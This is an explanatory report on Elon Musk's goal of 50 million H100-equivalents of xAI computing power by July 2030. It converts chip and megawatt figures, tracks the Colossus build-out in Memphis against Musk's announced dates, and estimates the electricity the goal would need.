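# Elon Musk's July 2025 goal of 50 million H100-equivalents of xAI computing power within five years

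## What did Musk say, and what is an H100-equivalent?

xAI is the artificial-intelligence company behind the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk launched it in July 2023 as an answer to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as Thomson (2024) recounts, and in 2024 it began building a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. On 22 July 2025 Musk announced how much computing power he wanted the company to have. The goal, he wrote on X, was "50 million in units of H100 equivalent-AI compute (but much better power-efficiency)", and he gave xAI five years to bring it online. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says xAI’s ‘Colossus 1’ Supercluster With 230K GPUs* (2025) reproduces the post. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that the industry now uses as a yardstick. Musk was therefore not promising to buy 50 million H100s. The target is an amount of computing power, which newer chips can supply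 in smaller numbers, and the deadline falls on 22 July 2030.

In another post that day, Musk said xAI was training Grok on 230,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) in a single Memphis cluster called Colossus 1. These included 30,000 GB200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. He said the first of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s would start coming online within weeks at a second complex, Colossus 2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, estimates in *Colossus 1* that the first cluster had 276,000 H100-equivalents on that date. Musk's goal therefore meant multiplying xAI's computing power by about 180.

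Musk's announcement came during a public contest over chip counts. Two days earlier, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had written that his company would bring well over a million GPUs online by the end of 2025 and that his team now had to work out how to "100x that lol". Windows Central's *Sam Altman needs 100 million AI GPUs worth $3 trillion* quotes the post. The trade press reported this as an ambition to run 100 million GPUs, as in TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is dreaming of running 100 million GPUs*. Musk's figure is at least partly checkable because he named a unit and a deadline, whereas Altman set no date for the hundredfold increase and did not specify which GPUs.

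### Later versions of the goal, and the merger

Musk mentioned the number again in August 2025, on the weekend when xAI released its Grok 2.5 model for anyone to download, according to Social Media Today. He wrote that he had thought about it some more and, as quoted by Barchart, that the 50 million figure "is about right. Eventually, billions".

On 24 December 2025 Musk went further and wrote that within five years xAI would have "more AI compute than everyone else combined". That target depends on how much everyone else builds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025. Fifty million is more than three times that total, but it may be less than half of the world's stock in 2030, so xAI could reach the July goal and still miss the December one. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk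 says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else* called 50 million a possibly plausible target but doubted that one company could outbuild Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Oracle together.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported that day in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. SpaceX accounted for $1 trillion of that valuation and xAI for $250 billion, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) links the purchase to Musk's plans for data centres in space. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public, and its filings include capacity figures, whereas earlier information came mostly from posts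 on X. The filings also set out a much larger ambition, reported by The Decoder, to launch satellites carrying 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year.

### The unit and the sum

One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak performance of one H100, meaning the speed on its data sheet in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). That speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but allows more operations per second.

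For 16-bit numbers, long the usual choice for training AI models, Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. Most work cannot use it, so the ordinary ("dense") speed is half as high, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. The goal in 16-bit terms is then

50,000,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s,

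or 50 zettaFLOP/s, since "zetta" stands for 10^21.

Several press reports got the total computing power wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs* gave it as 50 exaFLOP/s, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk says xAI will have 50 million 'H100 equivalent' Nvidia GPUs* repeated the figure. "Exa" stands for 10^18, so the figure is a thousand times too low. Fifty thousand H100s deliver 50 exaFLOP/s, and Colossus 1 had twice that many chips by September 2024. The error doesn't affect Tom's Hardware's chip counts, which it worked out from the correct 50 million. The "200 exaFLOPs" in TweakTown's *Elon Musk* looks like the same error applied to the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity.

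### How the number format changes the count

Epoch AI does its conversions in 8-bit numbers, because to its knowledge most of the largest training runs now use them, without sparsity. The rule in Epoch AI's *Methodology* amounts to this:

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

A chip's H100-equivalent value is its dense 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. Nvidia lists a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs at 720 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that for dense operations and dividing by 72 gives 5 × 10^15 per GPU, about 2.5 times an H100. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses the same rate in its estimates, where 110,000 GB200 processors and 110,000 GB300s each count as 278,000 H100e.

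Switching from 16 to 8 bits doesn't change this exchange rate, since both generations of chip double their speed when the bits halve. It does change the total, and 50 million H100e is about 99 zettaFLOP/s in 8-bit terms. Switching to 4 bits changes the exchange rate too, because Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit numbers and the H100 doesn't, so an H100 can do no better than its 8-bit speed. By Nvidia's specifications, a GB200 reaches 10 × 10^15 dense 4-bit operations per second, and for the GB300 Nvidia gives a rack figure that works out at 15 × 10^15. The table converts these speeds into H100-equivalents by arithmetic from the data sheets.

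| Counting rule | H100e per GB200 | H100e per GB300 | GB200s for 50 million H100e | GB300s for 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit or 8-bit speed, same format on both chips | 2.5 | 2.5 | 19.8 million | 19.8 million |
| New chip at 4 bits, H100 at 8 bits | 5.1 | 7.6 | 9.9 million | 6.6 million |
| New chip at 4 bits, H100 at 16 bits | 10.1 | 15.2 | 4.9 million | 3.3 million |

So the same goal can mean nearly 20 million GB300s or a little over 3 million. The bottom row compares unlike things, but the mistake is easy to make because chipmakers now put 4-bit speed first, while the figure people remember for the H100 is 10^15. The middle row has some support, since much of a large AI company's computing goes into inference, which means running finished models for users, and Epoch AI thinks a 4-bit format is more likely there. But a chip's performance also depends on how fast it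 reads its memory. The GB200 and GB300 both do so at about 8 terabytes per second, 2.4 times the H100's 3.35. That gain is close to the 8-bit exchange rate, and the GB300's extra 4-bit speed doesn't help when a job is limited by memory speed.

A looser measure is the 50-fold gain in "AI factory output" that Nvidia advertises for the GB300 over the H100's generation. Nvidia gets the 50 by multiplying a tenfold gain in speed for each user by a fivefold gain in output per megawatt. Neither figure measures operations per chip, but if each GB300 were counted as 50 H100s, Musk's goal would require only a million chips.

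Even careful readers can misread these data sheets. Tom's Hardware credited the B300, the GPU inside GB300 systems, with 2.2 times the 16-bit speed of the B200, and projected further doublings from there to argue that 650,000 chips of a future generation might be enough. But Nvidia lists identical 16-bit speeds for the GB200 and GB300 racks, so the projection starts from a doubling that did not happen. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also reports that only the 4-bit speed and the memory improved. The 2.2 figure seems to come from comparing a speed with sparsity to one without.

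The name "GB200" is also ambiguous. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two GPUs, so Tom's Hardware read Musk's 550,000 GB200s and GB300s as more than a million GPUs. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs. The electricity figures in SpaceX's share prospectus, given below, support Epoch AI's reading.

### Four kinds of megawatt

Companies often state the size of a data centre in megawatts, as SpaceX has mostly done since the merger. A megawatt figure can refer to the GPUs alone, the servers that hold them, all the IT equipment including the network, or the whole site including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that for Blackwell systems at full load, the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs, all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the site draws about 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment, so the whole site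 draws 2.44 times as much as the GPUs.

The first cluster at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI dates to October 2025, shows how far apart the figures lie. SpaceX's prospectus describes it as about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", a term that Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Applying the factors above, one and the same cluster is

- 137 megawatts of GPUs,
- 210 megawatts of servers,
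- 239 megawatts of IT power,
- 335 megawatts for the whole site.

The 210 megawatts come to 1.9 kilowatts per processor, so the processors in the prospectus are single GPUs. A Blackwell GPU rated at 1.2 kilowatts needs about 1.8 kilowatts when its share of the server's power is included, and a module with two GPUs would need twice that.

SpaceX's quarterly results use another term, "nameplate compute". Nameplate capacity is a rated maximum, which can be higher than what runs on a given day. Bavto (2026) tabulates the company's figures, which start at 400 megawatts for the second quarter of 2025 and reach 1.0 gigawatt in the first quarter of 2026. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) gives a figure of 1.4 gigawatts as of 30 June 2026. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 340 megawatts of IT power in July 2025. Epoch AI also estimates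 that AI data centres typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

These distinctions matter for interpreting Musk's more recent targets. After SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August 2026, Sataua reported a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, with close to 15 more likely if there were delays. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported up to 10 gigawatts of computing power by the same date, and The Decoder reported a capacity closer to ten gigawatts than five. The reports need not contradict each other, because a company can have power lines and cooling plant ready well before it has the chips, and only the chips count towards 50 million H100e.

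### What would count as reaching the goal

Musk specified the quantity and the date but little else. He did not name a number format, and that choice alone can change the number of GB300s required by a factor of six. He also did not say whether xAI had to own the chips. In his other post that day, he said cloud providers were handling Grok's inference, so xAI was already using rented computers as well as its own. Since then, SpaceX has begun leasing computing power to other AI firms, including all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Colossus 1, which Musk was boasting about in July 2025, would therefore contribute nothing to the goal if only chips that serve Grok counted.

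"Online" is also vague. It could mean that the chips are in the building, have power, or are in use. 3DTested reported that when Musk announced on 19 January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's satellite analysis found cooling for only about 350 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which used the Memphis site as one of its two cases, also found that company announcements did not always match activity on the ground. A company statement would therefore not be enough to show that the goal had been reached.

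Since the merger with SpaceX, "xAI" could mean either the SpaceXAI business or all of SpaceX. The narrower reading is hard to check from outside because one company now holds all the chips, leases and accounts. Tesla, Musk's car company, is a separate firm, and its computers belong to neither SpaceXAI nor SpaceX.

Every later comparison with the goal uses its most checkable reading. On this reading, SpaceX succeeds if by 22 July 2030 it owns chips totaling 50 million H100e at Epoch AI's 8-bit rate and has them installed, powered and running, on the ground or in orbit. Chips it leases out count, because it built and owns that capacity, but chips it rents from others do not. Using only the 8-bit rate makes the goal harder to reach, while counting chips leased to customers makes it easier. The reading is also practical because Epoch AI already publishes estimates in this form for both Memphis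 sites.

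## How much computing power has been built in Memphis since?

By early December 2026, the two Memphis complexes held roughly 1.75 million H100e, a little over six times the July 2025 level and 3.5 percent of the goal. Most of this total comes from Epoch AI's site estimates, but the figure for the newest addition is converted from megawatts.

### The build so far

Work on Colossus 1 began around 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared beside a former Electrolux factory. SpaceX says in its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share sale, that it brought the first cluster of about 100,000 H100s online in 122 days. This fits Epoch AI's timeline, which puts 25,000 H100e at the site by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, 131 days after the road work. By February 2025 xAI had doubled the cluster with more H100s and with H200s, which have more memory but each count as one H100e. In July it added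 30,000 Blackwell GPUs.

Colossus 1 has not grown since then. Epoch AI lowers its estimate to 209,000 H100e for September and October 2025, when xAI had removed some of the chillers and a third substation was not yet connected. All later growth in Memphis has come from Colossus 2, which straddles the state line between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi.

| Date | Site | Chips added | H100e at the site | IT power |
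|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 50,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| 22 July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| 19 October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 220,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
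| 6 December 2026 | Colossus 2 | about 145,000 GB300s (arithmetic) | about 1,480,000 (arithmetic) | 1,246 MW |

The first six rows come from Epoch AI. The 1,246 megawatts in the last row come from *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, published on 6 December by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Its figures for two rival sites are identical to Epoch AI's, so the 1,246-megawatt figure is probably a newer Epoch AI estimate. The conversion to H100e assumes that the 300 megawatts added since June power GB300s and provide about 1,220 H100e per megawatt, as in the previous expansion.

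At that size, Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre in operation. A month earlier it was second. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 megawatts, behind the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic (1,037) and ahead of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824). The 2028 plans for four competing sites exceed the 1,531 megawatts Epoch AI then projected for Colossus 2. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater complex in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts.

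### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so a site can run only as many servers as it can cool. Cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the chillers and fans in the images and uses a model of their capacity to estimate IT power. In September 2025, it counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 megawatts. It uses permits, company statements and drone pictures for details the satellite images don't show.

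When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it instead multiplies the chip count by the server power per chip, a method it considers more reliable. Overall, it estimates that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 1,246 megawatts, that range is about 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

The chip counts for Colossus 2 come from SpaceX's prospectus, which lists the 210-megawatt first cluster, a second with 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts, and a next phase with at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI's three steps are based on the same figures, converted to other units. Together, the clusters have 830 megawatts of server power, or 946 megawatts including the network, and their 440,000 Blackwell GPUs are equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s.

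The prospectus and Epoch AI do not independently confirm the chip counts, because one got them from the other. The images provide a separate check on whether the site could run that many chips, and when. Epoch AI calculated that in June 2026 the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the on-site generation about 900. Both figures are a little under 946 megawatts, but well within the margin of error.

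The June step is the least certain of the three. SpaceX described the first two clusters as already online but the third only as expected. Epoch AI concluded from the cooling and power equipment that SpaceX had finished it. The estimate could also be too low, since the prospectus gives minimums for that phase.

### SpaceX's own figures

SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate compute capacity on 30 September 2026, up from 1.4 gigawatts three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). To get this figure, the company multiplies the number of GPUs installed in its data centres by their "all-in power draw". The measure excludes cooling and electrical losses, so it is close to Epoch AI's IT power. But it covers all of the company's sites, while the 1,246 megawatts are for Colossus 2 alone.

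SpaceX's figures are higher than Epoch AI's estimates for both Memphis complexes combined. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt for 31 March 2026, when Epoch AI's estimates totaled about 0.83, and 1.4 gigawatts for 30 June, compared with Epoch AI's 1.29 for the middle of that month. Part of the gap may be estimation error. Another likely cause is that SpaceX reports "installed" capacity, which includes a chip once it is in the building, while Epoch AI tries to estimate what the site can run. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that its figure does not represent actual consumption or use.

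The company plans to have much more computing power by the end of 2026. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that the additions would bring the total to nearly 1.44 million GPUs. On 20 October, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, forecast that nameplate capacity would approach 2 gigawatts by the end of that month and reach 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year.

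Those two forecasts appear to describe the same build. Subtracting 660,000 from 1.44 million leaves 780,000 GPUs in September, which equals the 230,000 at Colossus 1 plus 550,000 at Colossus 2. If all the new chips are GB300s, the 1.44 million GPUs would draw about 2.9 gigawatts of IT power, which is within Johnsen's range. Those GPUs would supply about 3.3 million H100e, or nearly 7 percent of Musk's goal.

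They may not all be running by then. Morales also reported that the company was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring the systems fully online, so some chips could be installed, and counted in the nameplate figure, before they have electricity.

### Musk's dates against the record

In July 2025 Musk said the first of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s would start coming online at Colossus 2 within weeks. On 8 September the gas turbines meant to power the site were in place but not fully connected. Epoch AI dates the first cluster to 19 October, nearly 13 weeks after Musk's post. If "within weeks" meant about a month, he was one to two months late. He set no date for the full 550,000. Epoch AI counted 440,000 in mid-June 2026, and judging by the September totals, the company had reached 550,000 by September, about 14 months after the announcement.

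SpaceX says in its prospectus that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days. That can cover only the last part of the work, because crews had started clearing land there by 28 February 2025, more than six months before the turbines were ready. The company compares the 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land, but Colossus 2, like Colossus 1, began with an existing building. The second cluster, which SpaceX says took 64 days, extended a site that already had power and cooling.

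Musk's least accurate claim was his 17 January 2026 announcement that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 239 megawatts on 13 January, when one new array of cooling fans was almost complete and two more were under construction. The site passed one gigawatt of IT power between mid-June and early December, five to eleven months after the announcement. Counting cooling and electrical losses, at Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4, it passed one gigawatt between early April and mid-June, roughly three to five months after the announcement.

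SpaceX's own filing also contradicts him. It lists about 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined as of 31 March, ten weeks after the post. The prospectus calls the company the first to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster, but its glossary defines that term to include infrastructure *designed* to consume about a gigawatt.

Musk's latest promise, made on 6 December 2026, is still pending. He wrote that the IT power of Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days, which would mean close to 2.5 gigawatts around 5 January 2027. The site would need almost exactly that much for the 1.21 million Blackwell GPUs in the September plan, so the post appears to repeat the year-end target with a delay of a few days.

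Past building rates make a doubling within a month hard to believe, since it would require another 1,246 megawatts. The fastest growth Epoch AI has recorded at the site was 456 megawatts in 70 days, from April to June 2026, and the site has gained only about 300 megawatts in the nearly six months since. In August, Epoch AI projected 1,531 megawatts for late February 2027, and the December estimate is already approaching that figure.

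A sudden jump is possible if many chips are already installed and waiting for electricity, as the nameplate figures suggest. A week earlier, Musk had said that a new grid connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility had not confirmed the amount or a date, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceX has been trying to speed up the work. In an internal email from early October, it offered employees 20 percent extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis or Southaven.

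These cases show that xAI builds what Musk announces, at a pace few other companies have matched, but usually months after he says it will be or already is in place. Such a delay would matter little over five years if it stayed constant, but it may grow, because each new target is larger and requires more construction.

### Who uses the machines

When Musk set the goal, xAI was building computers to train Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes it started using the site around the beginning of June. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in the first two months. The passage of SpaceX's filing quoted by Willison (2026) describes capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", although news reports often give the rent as the price of Colossus 1 alone. The contract runs through May 2029, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

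Google followed in June, agreeing to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $8,400 a month per GPU, though the price also includes processors, memory and other components. SpaceX had to supply the chips by 30 September, and after a month's grace Google could cancel or pay only for what it received, according to 董, in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元*. SpaceX seems to have delivered, since by late November Musk said that Google wanted more capacity, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026) reported. From 2027, either side can leave this contract too on 90 days' notice.

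Cursor, which makes a programming tool, also runs on Colossus 2. It began as an outside partner, but SpaceX has since bought it, so its share of the computing power is now internal use.

Renting out computers has become a large part of SpaceX's business, but it probably brought in less than half of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Three months of rent from Anthropic and Google at the full rate would come to $6.5 billion, or 45 percent, and Google was still paying a reduced rate. The whole AI segment brought in $7.56 billion, but this included advertising, Grok and Cursor. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, gives a higher estimate of more than half of the company's income. Udinmwen also reports that Musk has told engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence and has sidelined internal projects such as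 Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator.

SpaceX's own share can only be estimated. Google's 110,000 chips are equivalent to about 278,000 H100e if they are Blackwells, which they must be if they are in Colossus 2. If Anthropic pays the same rent per H100e as Google, its $1.25 billion covers about 380,000 H100e, or all of Colossus 1 and about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2. Anthropic's actual share is probably larger, because older chips normally rent for less. On these assumptions, at most about 1.1 million of the 1.75 million H100e remain for Grok, Cursor and SpaceX's other AI work.

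If the goal counts all the computing power SpaceX owns, including what it leases to others, the company has reached 3.5 percent of it. If only computing for the company's own models and products counts, the figure is just over 2 percent. Because the leases have short notice periods, SpaceX could take back most of the leased capacity within months, but it would give up about $26 billion a year in rent.

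## How much electricity would the goal need, and where could it come from?

Fifty million H100e would probably need 16 to 20 gigawatts of IT power, or about 23 to 27 gigawatts once cooling and electrical losses are included. For scale, Epoch AI puts New York City's peak demand at 11 gigawatts. The total depends mainly on which chips SpaceX installs between now and 2030, because newer chips do much more computation per watt.

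### From watts to gigawatts

The simplest calculation uses the H100 itself, which has a rated power of 700 watts:

50,000,000 × 700 W = 35 GW.

Tom's Hardware published this figure the day after Musk's post and compared it to the output of 35 nuclear power plants. The figure covers only the GPUs. In September 2024, the first cluster at Colossus 1 had 139 megawatts of IT power for 100,000 H100s, or 1,390 watts each, about twice the chip's rated power. At that rate, the goal would take about 70 gigawatts.

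By July 2025, when Colossus 1 also had 30,000 Blackwell chips, its average had fallen to about 1,230 watts per H100e. Colossus 2, which has only Blackwells, averages 845 watts per H100e, based on Epoch AI's latest estimate of 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e. At that efficiency, 50 million H100e would need about 42 gigawatts of IT power, and the sites as a whole would need 59. All the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so Musk can't plausibly reach the goal with today's Blackwells.

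### What better chips change

Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, chips installed in 2030 would need about 220 watts per H100e, and 50 million H100e would draw 11 gigawatts. The actual total would be higher because SpaceX can't wait until 2030 to buy everything at once, and the chips it installs earlier will keep using more power per H100e.

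Suppose instead that SpaceX multiplies its computing power by about 2.5 every year from December 2026, the steady rate needed to go from 1.75 million H100e to 50 million by July 2030. If each year's new chips are 40 percent more efficient and the company retires none of the old ones, all the chips together would need about 16 gigawatts. The chips installed by the end of 2028 would supply 22 percent of the computing power but use 38 percent of the electricity.

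The 40 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which measured 16-bit performance. Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, has improved much more at 8 bits, the format used here to count H100e. Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU at 17.5 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second, or 8.8 H100e. It says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of these GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 283 watts per H100e.

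Nvidia's figure may be optimistic. Tom's Hardware reported that the Rubin GPU alone draws 1,800 watts. With the overheads that Epoch AI uses for Blackwell servers and networks, each GPU would need about 3.1 kilowatts of IT power, or 355 watts per H100e. By either figure, Rubin is two to three times as efficient as Colossus 2 is now. The gain nearly disappears at 16 bits, where SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, puts Rubin at about 1.6 times the speed of the GB200. At 16 bits, the goal would need 31 gigawatts even by Nvidia's power figure.

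Musk says SpaceX will build only with Vera Rubin chips from now on, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. The company plans to end 2026 with 3.3 million H100e, drawing 2.9 gigawatts. If it does, and Rubin chips supply the other 46.7 million, it would need 16 to 20 gigawatts. Rubin's successors should lower that number.

| Assumption (all totals by arithmetic) | Watts per H100e | IT power for 50 million H100e | With cooling and losses |
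|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, as at Colossus 1 in September 2024 | 1,390 | 70 GW | 97 GW |
| Colossus 1 in July 2025 | 1,230 | 62 GW | 86 GW |
| Colossus 2 in December 2026 | 845 | 42 GW | 59 GW |
| Steady growth, chips 40 percent more efficient each year | about 320 | 16 GW | 23 GW |
| Planned 2026 fleet, then only Rubin | 320 to 390 | 16 to 20 GW | 23 to 27 GW |

In July 2025 Tom's Hardware projected much lower totals of 9.37 gigawatts with Rubin chips and 4.685 gigawatts with Feynman, a later generation. It assumed that Rubin would reach 9,600 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but Nvidia now lists 4,000 trillion, which raises the Rubin total to 22.5 gigawatts. Using 8-bit performance instead gives 10.2 gigawatts, which is close to the original figure by coincidence. Tom's Hardware also counted only the GPUs. Adding servers, networks and cooling raises the 8-bit total to about 25 gigawatts.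 The Feynman figure assumed that efficiency would double again, which Tom's Hardware called speculation. Doubling Rubin's actual 8-bit efficiency would give about 12 gigawatts for the whole site.

### Ten gigawatts, then thirteen

SpaceX's near-term plans are now on the same scale as the 2025 goal. In August 2026 Musk told employees that the company was aiming for 10 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. In October he said he was "highly confident" that SpaceX could build 10 gigawatts in 2027 alone. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* treats this as an addition to about 3 existing gigawatts, for a total of about 13.

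At Colossus 2's 845 watts per H100e, 10 gigawatts would power about 12 million H100e, and 13 gigawatts about 15 million. If all the new capacity used Rubin chips, 10 gigawatts would power 23 to 28 million, and 13 gigawatts 31 to 39 million. So if SpaceX met the October target with the chips it says it will use, it would have most of the 50 million two and a half years before the deadline.

SemiAnalysis's *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, August 2026) expected the company to reach about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, November 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, extended the argument to 13 gigawatts. It counts 3.6 gigawatts under construction, over 9 gigawatts of identified data-centre capacity, and over 8 gigawatts of power supply under Musk's control. It also cites the speed of construction at Colossus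 2, where a new building nicknamed MiniHard was on course for 450 to 500 megawatts about five months after its walls started going up.

SemiAnalysis sells the databases behind these counts, and both articles advertise them and put part of the evidence behind a paywall. The counts may be accurate, but outsiders can't easily check them. Even if they are, they fall short of 13 gigawatts. SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, and adding everything under construction brings that to 5.3. In early November, construction had not started on nearly 8 gigawatts of the target. Knuhtsen and colleagues also find less power than data-centre capacity, and remark that SpaceX often identifies a site's power supply only after construction has begun.

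The required pace is the best reason for doubt. Building ten gigawatts in a year means adding about 830 megawatts a month, and the fastest growth Epoch AI has recorded at Colossus 2 was about 200 megawatts a month. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. SpaceX is quicker, but Colossus 2 still took at least 15 months to go from land clearing to its first gigawatt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concede that building over 10 gigawatts in one year "will be a different story", because SpaceX will have to search the whole country for land with gas supplies and easy permits.

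Adam Jonas, an analyst at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, is more cautious. He expects about 8 gigawatts in 2028 and 16 by 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*, which is well behind Musk's schedule. But 16 gigawatts could just about power 50 million H100e if the chips are new enough, so SpaceX could miss the 2027 target by years and still have enough power for the 2030 goal.

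### How Memphis got power quickly

A large new grid connection can take years, so xAI rented gas turbines mounted on trailers, which a crew can haul in and connect within weeks. Its main supplier was Solaris Energy Infrastructure. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that about 400 of Solaris's 600 megawatts of turbines were already serving xAI, and that xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts of Solaris's orders. Most of those 1,140 megawatts were to go to a joint venture in which xAI holds 49.9 percent.

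Colossus 2's turbines are in Southaven, on the Mississippi side of the state line. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have chosen the site to get approval faster, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say xAI chose it to avoid permitting.

In August 2025, a consultant for the company told Mississippi's environmental regulator to expect 16 temporary turbines, according to court documents cited in a letter published by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026). There were 18 by the end of that month, 27 by early January 2026, 57 by 9 May and 60 in June. The company says those 60 can generate at least 1,445 megawatts.

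That is enough for about 1,030 megawatts of IT power if every turbine runs at full output. Epoch AI now estimates 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which would require about 1,740 megawatts for the whole site at full load. Colossus 2 must therefore either have more turbines than in June or draw the rest from the grid. SemiAnalysis had already counted 69 turbines in July.

Musk has also bought APR Energy, which owns trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines with a combined capacity of more than a gigawatt (Morales 2026, *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*). Neither side announced the deal, which became public through a filing with the Federal Trade Commission. Owning the turbines lets Musk move them to another site when permanent power arrives.

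In March 2026, SpaceX obtained air permits for a gas plant with 41 turbines to power Colossus 2 permanently. This is probably the 1.2-gigawatt plant it needs for this year's new chips. SpaceX is also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at the site, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The batteries don't generate electricity, but they can absorb sudden swings in demand and cover short outages. They could run the site at its current full load for a little over three hours.

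### The dispute over air permits

The trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven have run without air permits. The US Clean Air Act treats stationary sources of pollution, such as power plants, differently from mobile ones, such as vehicles. The company says that turbines on trailers are mobile and can operate for up to a year without a permit. The NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, sued in federal court in Mississippi in April 2026, arguing that the turbines are an unpermitted power plant.

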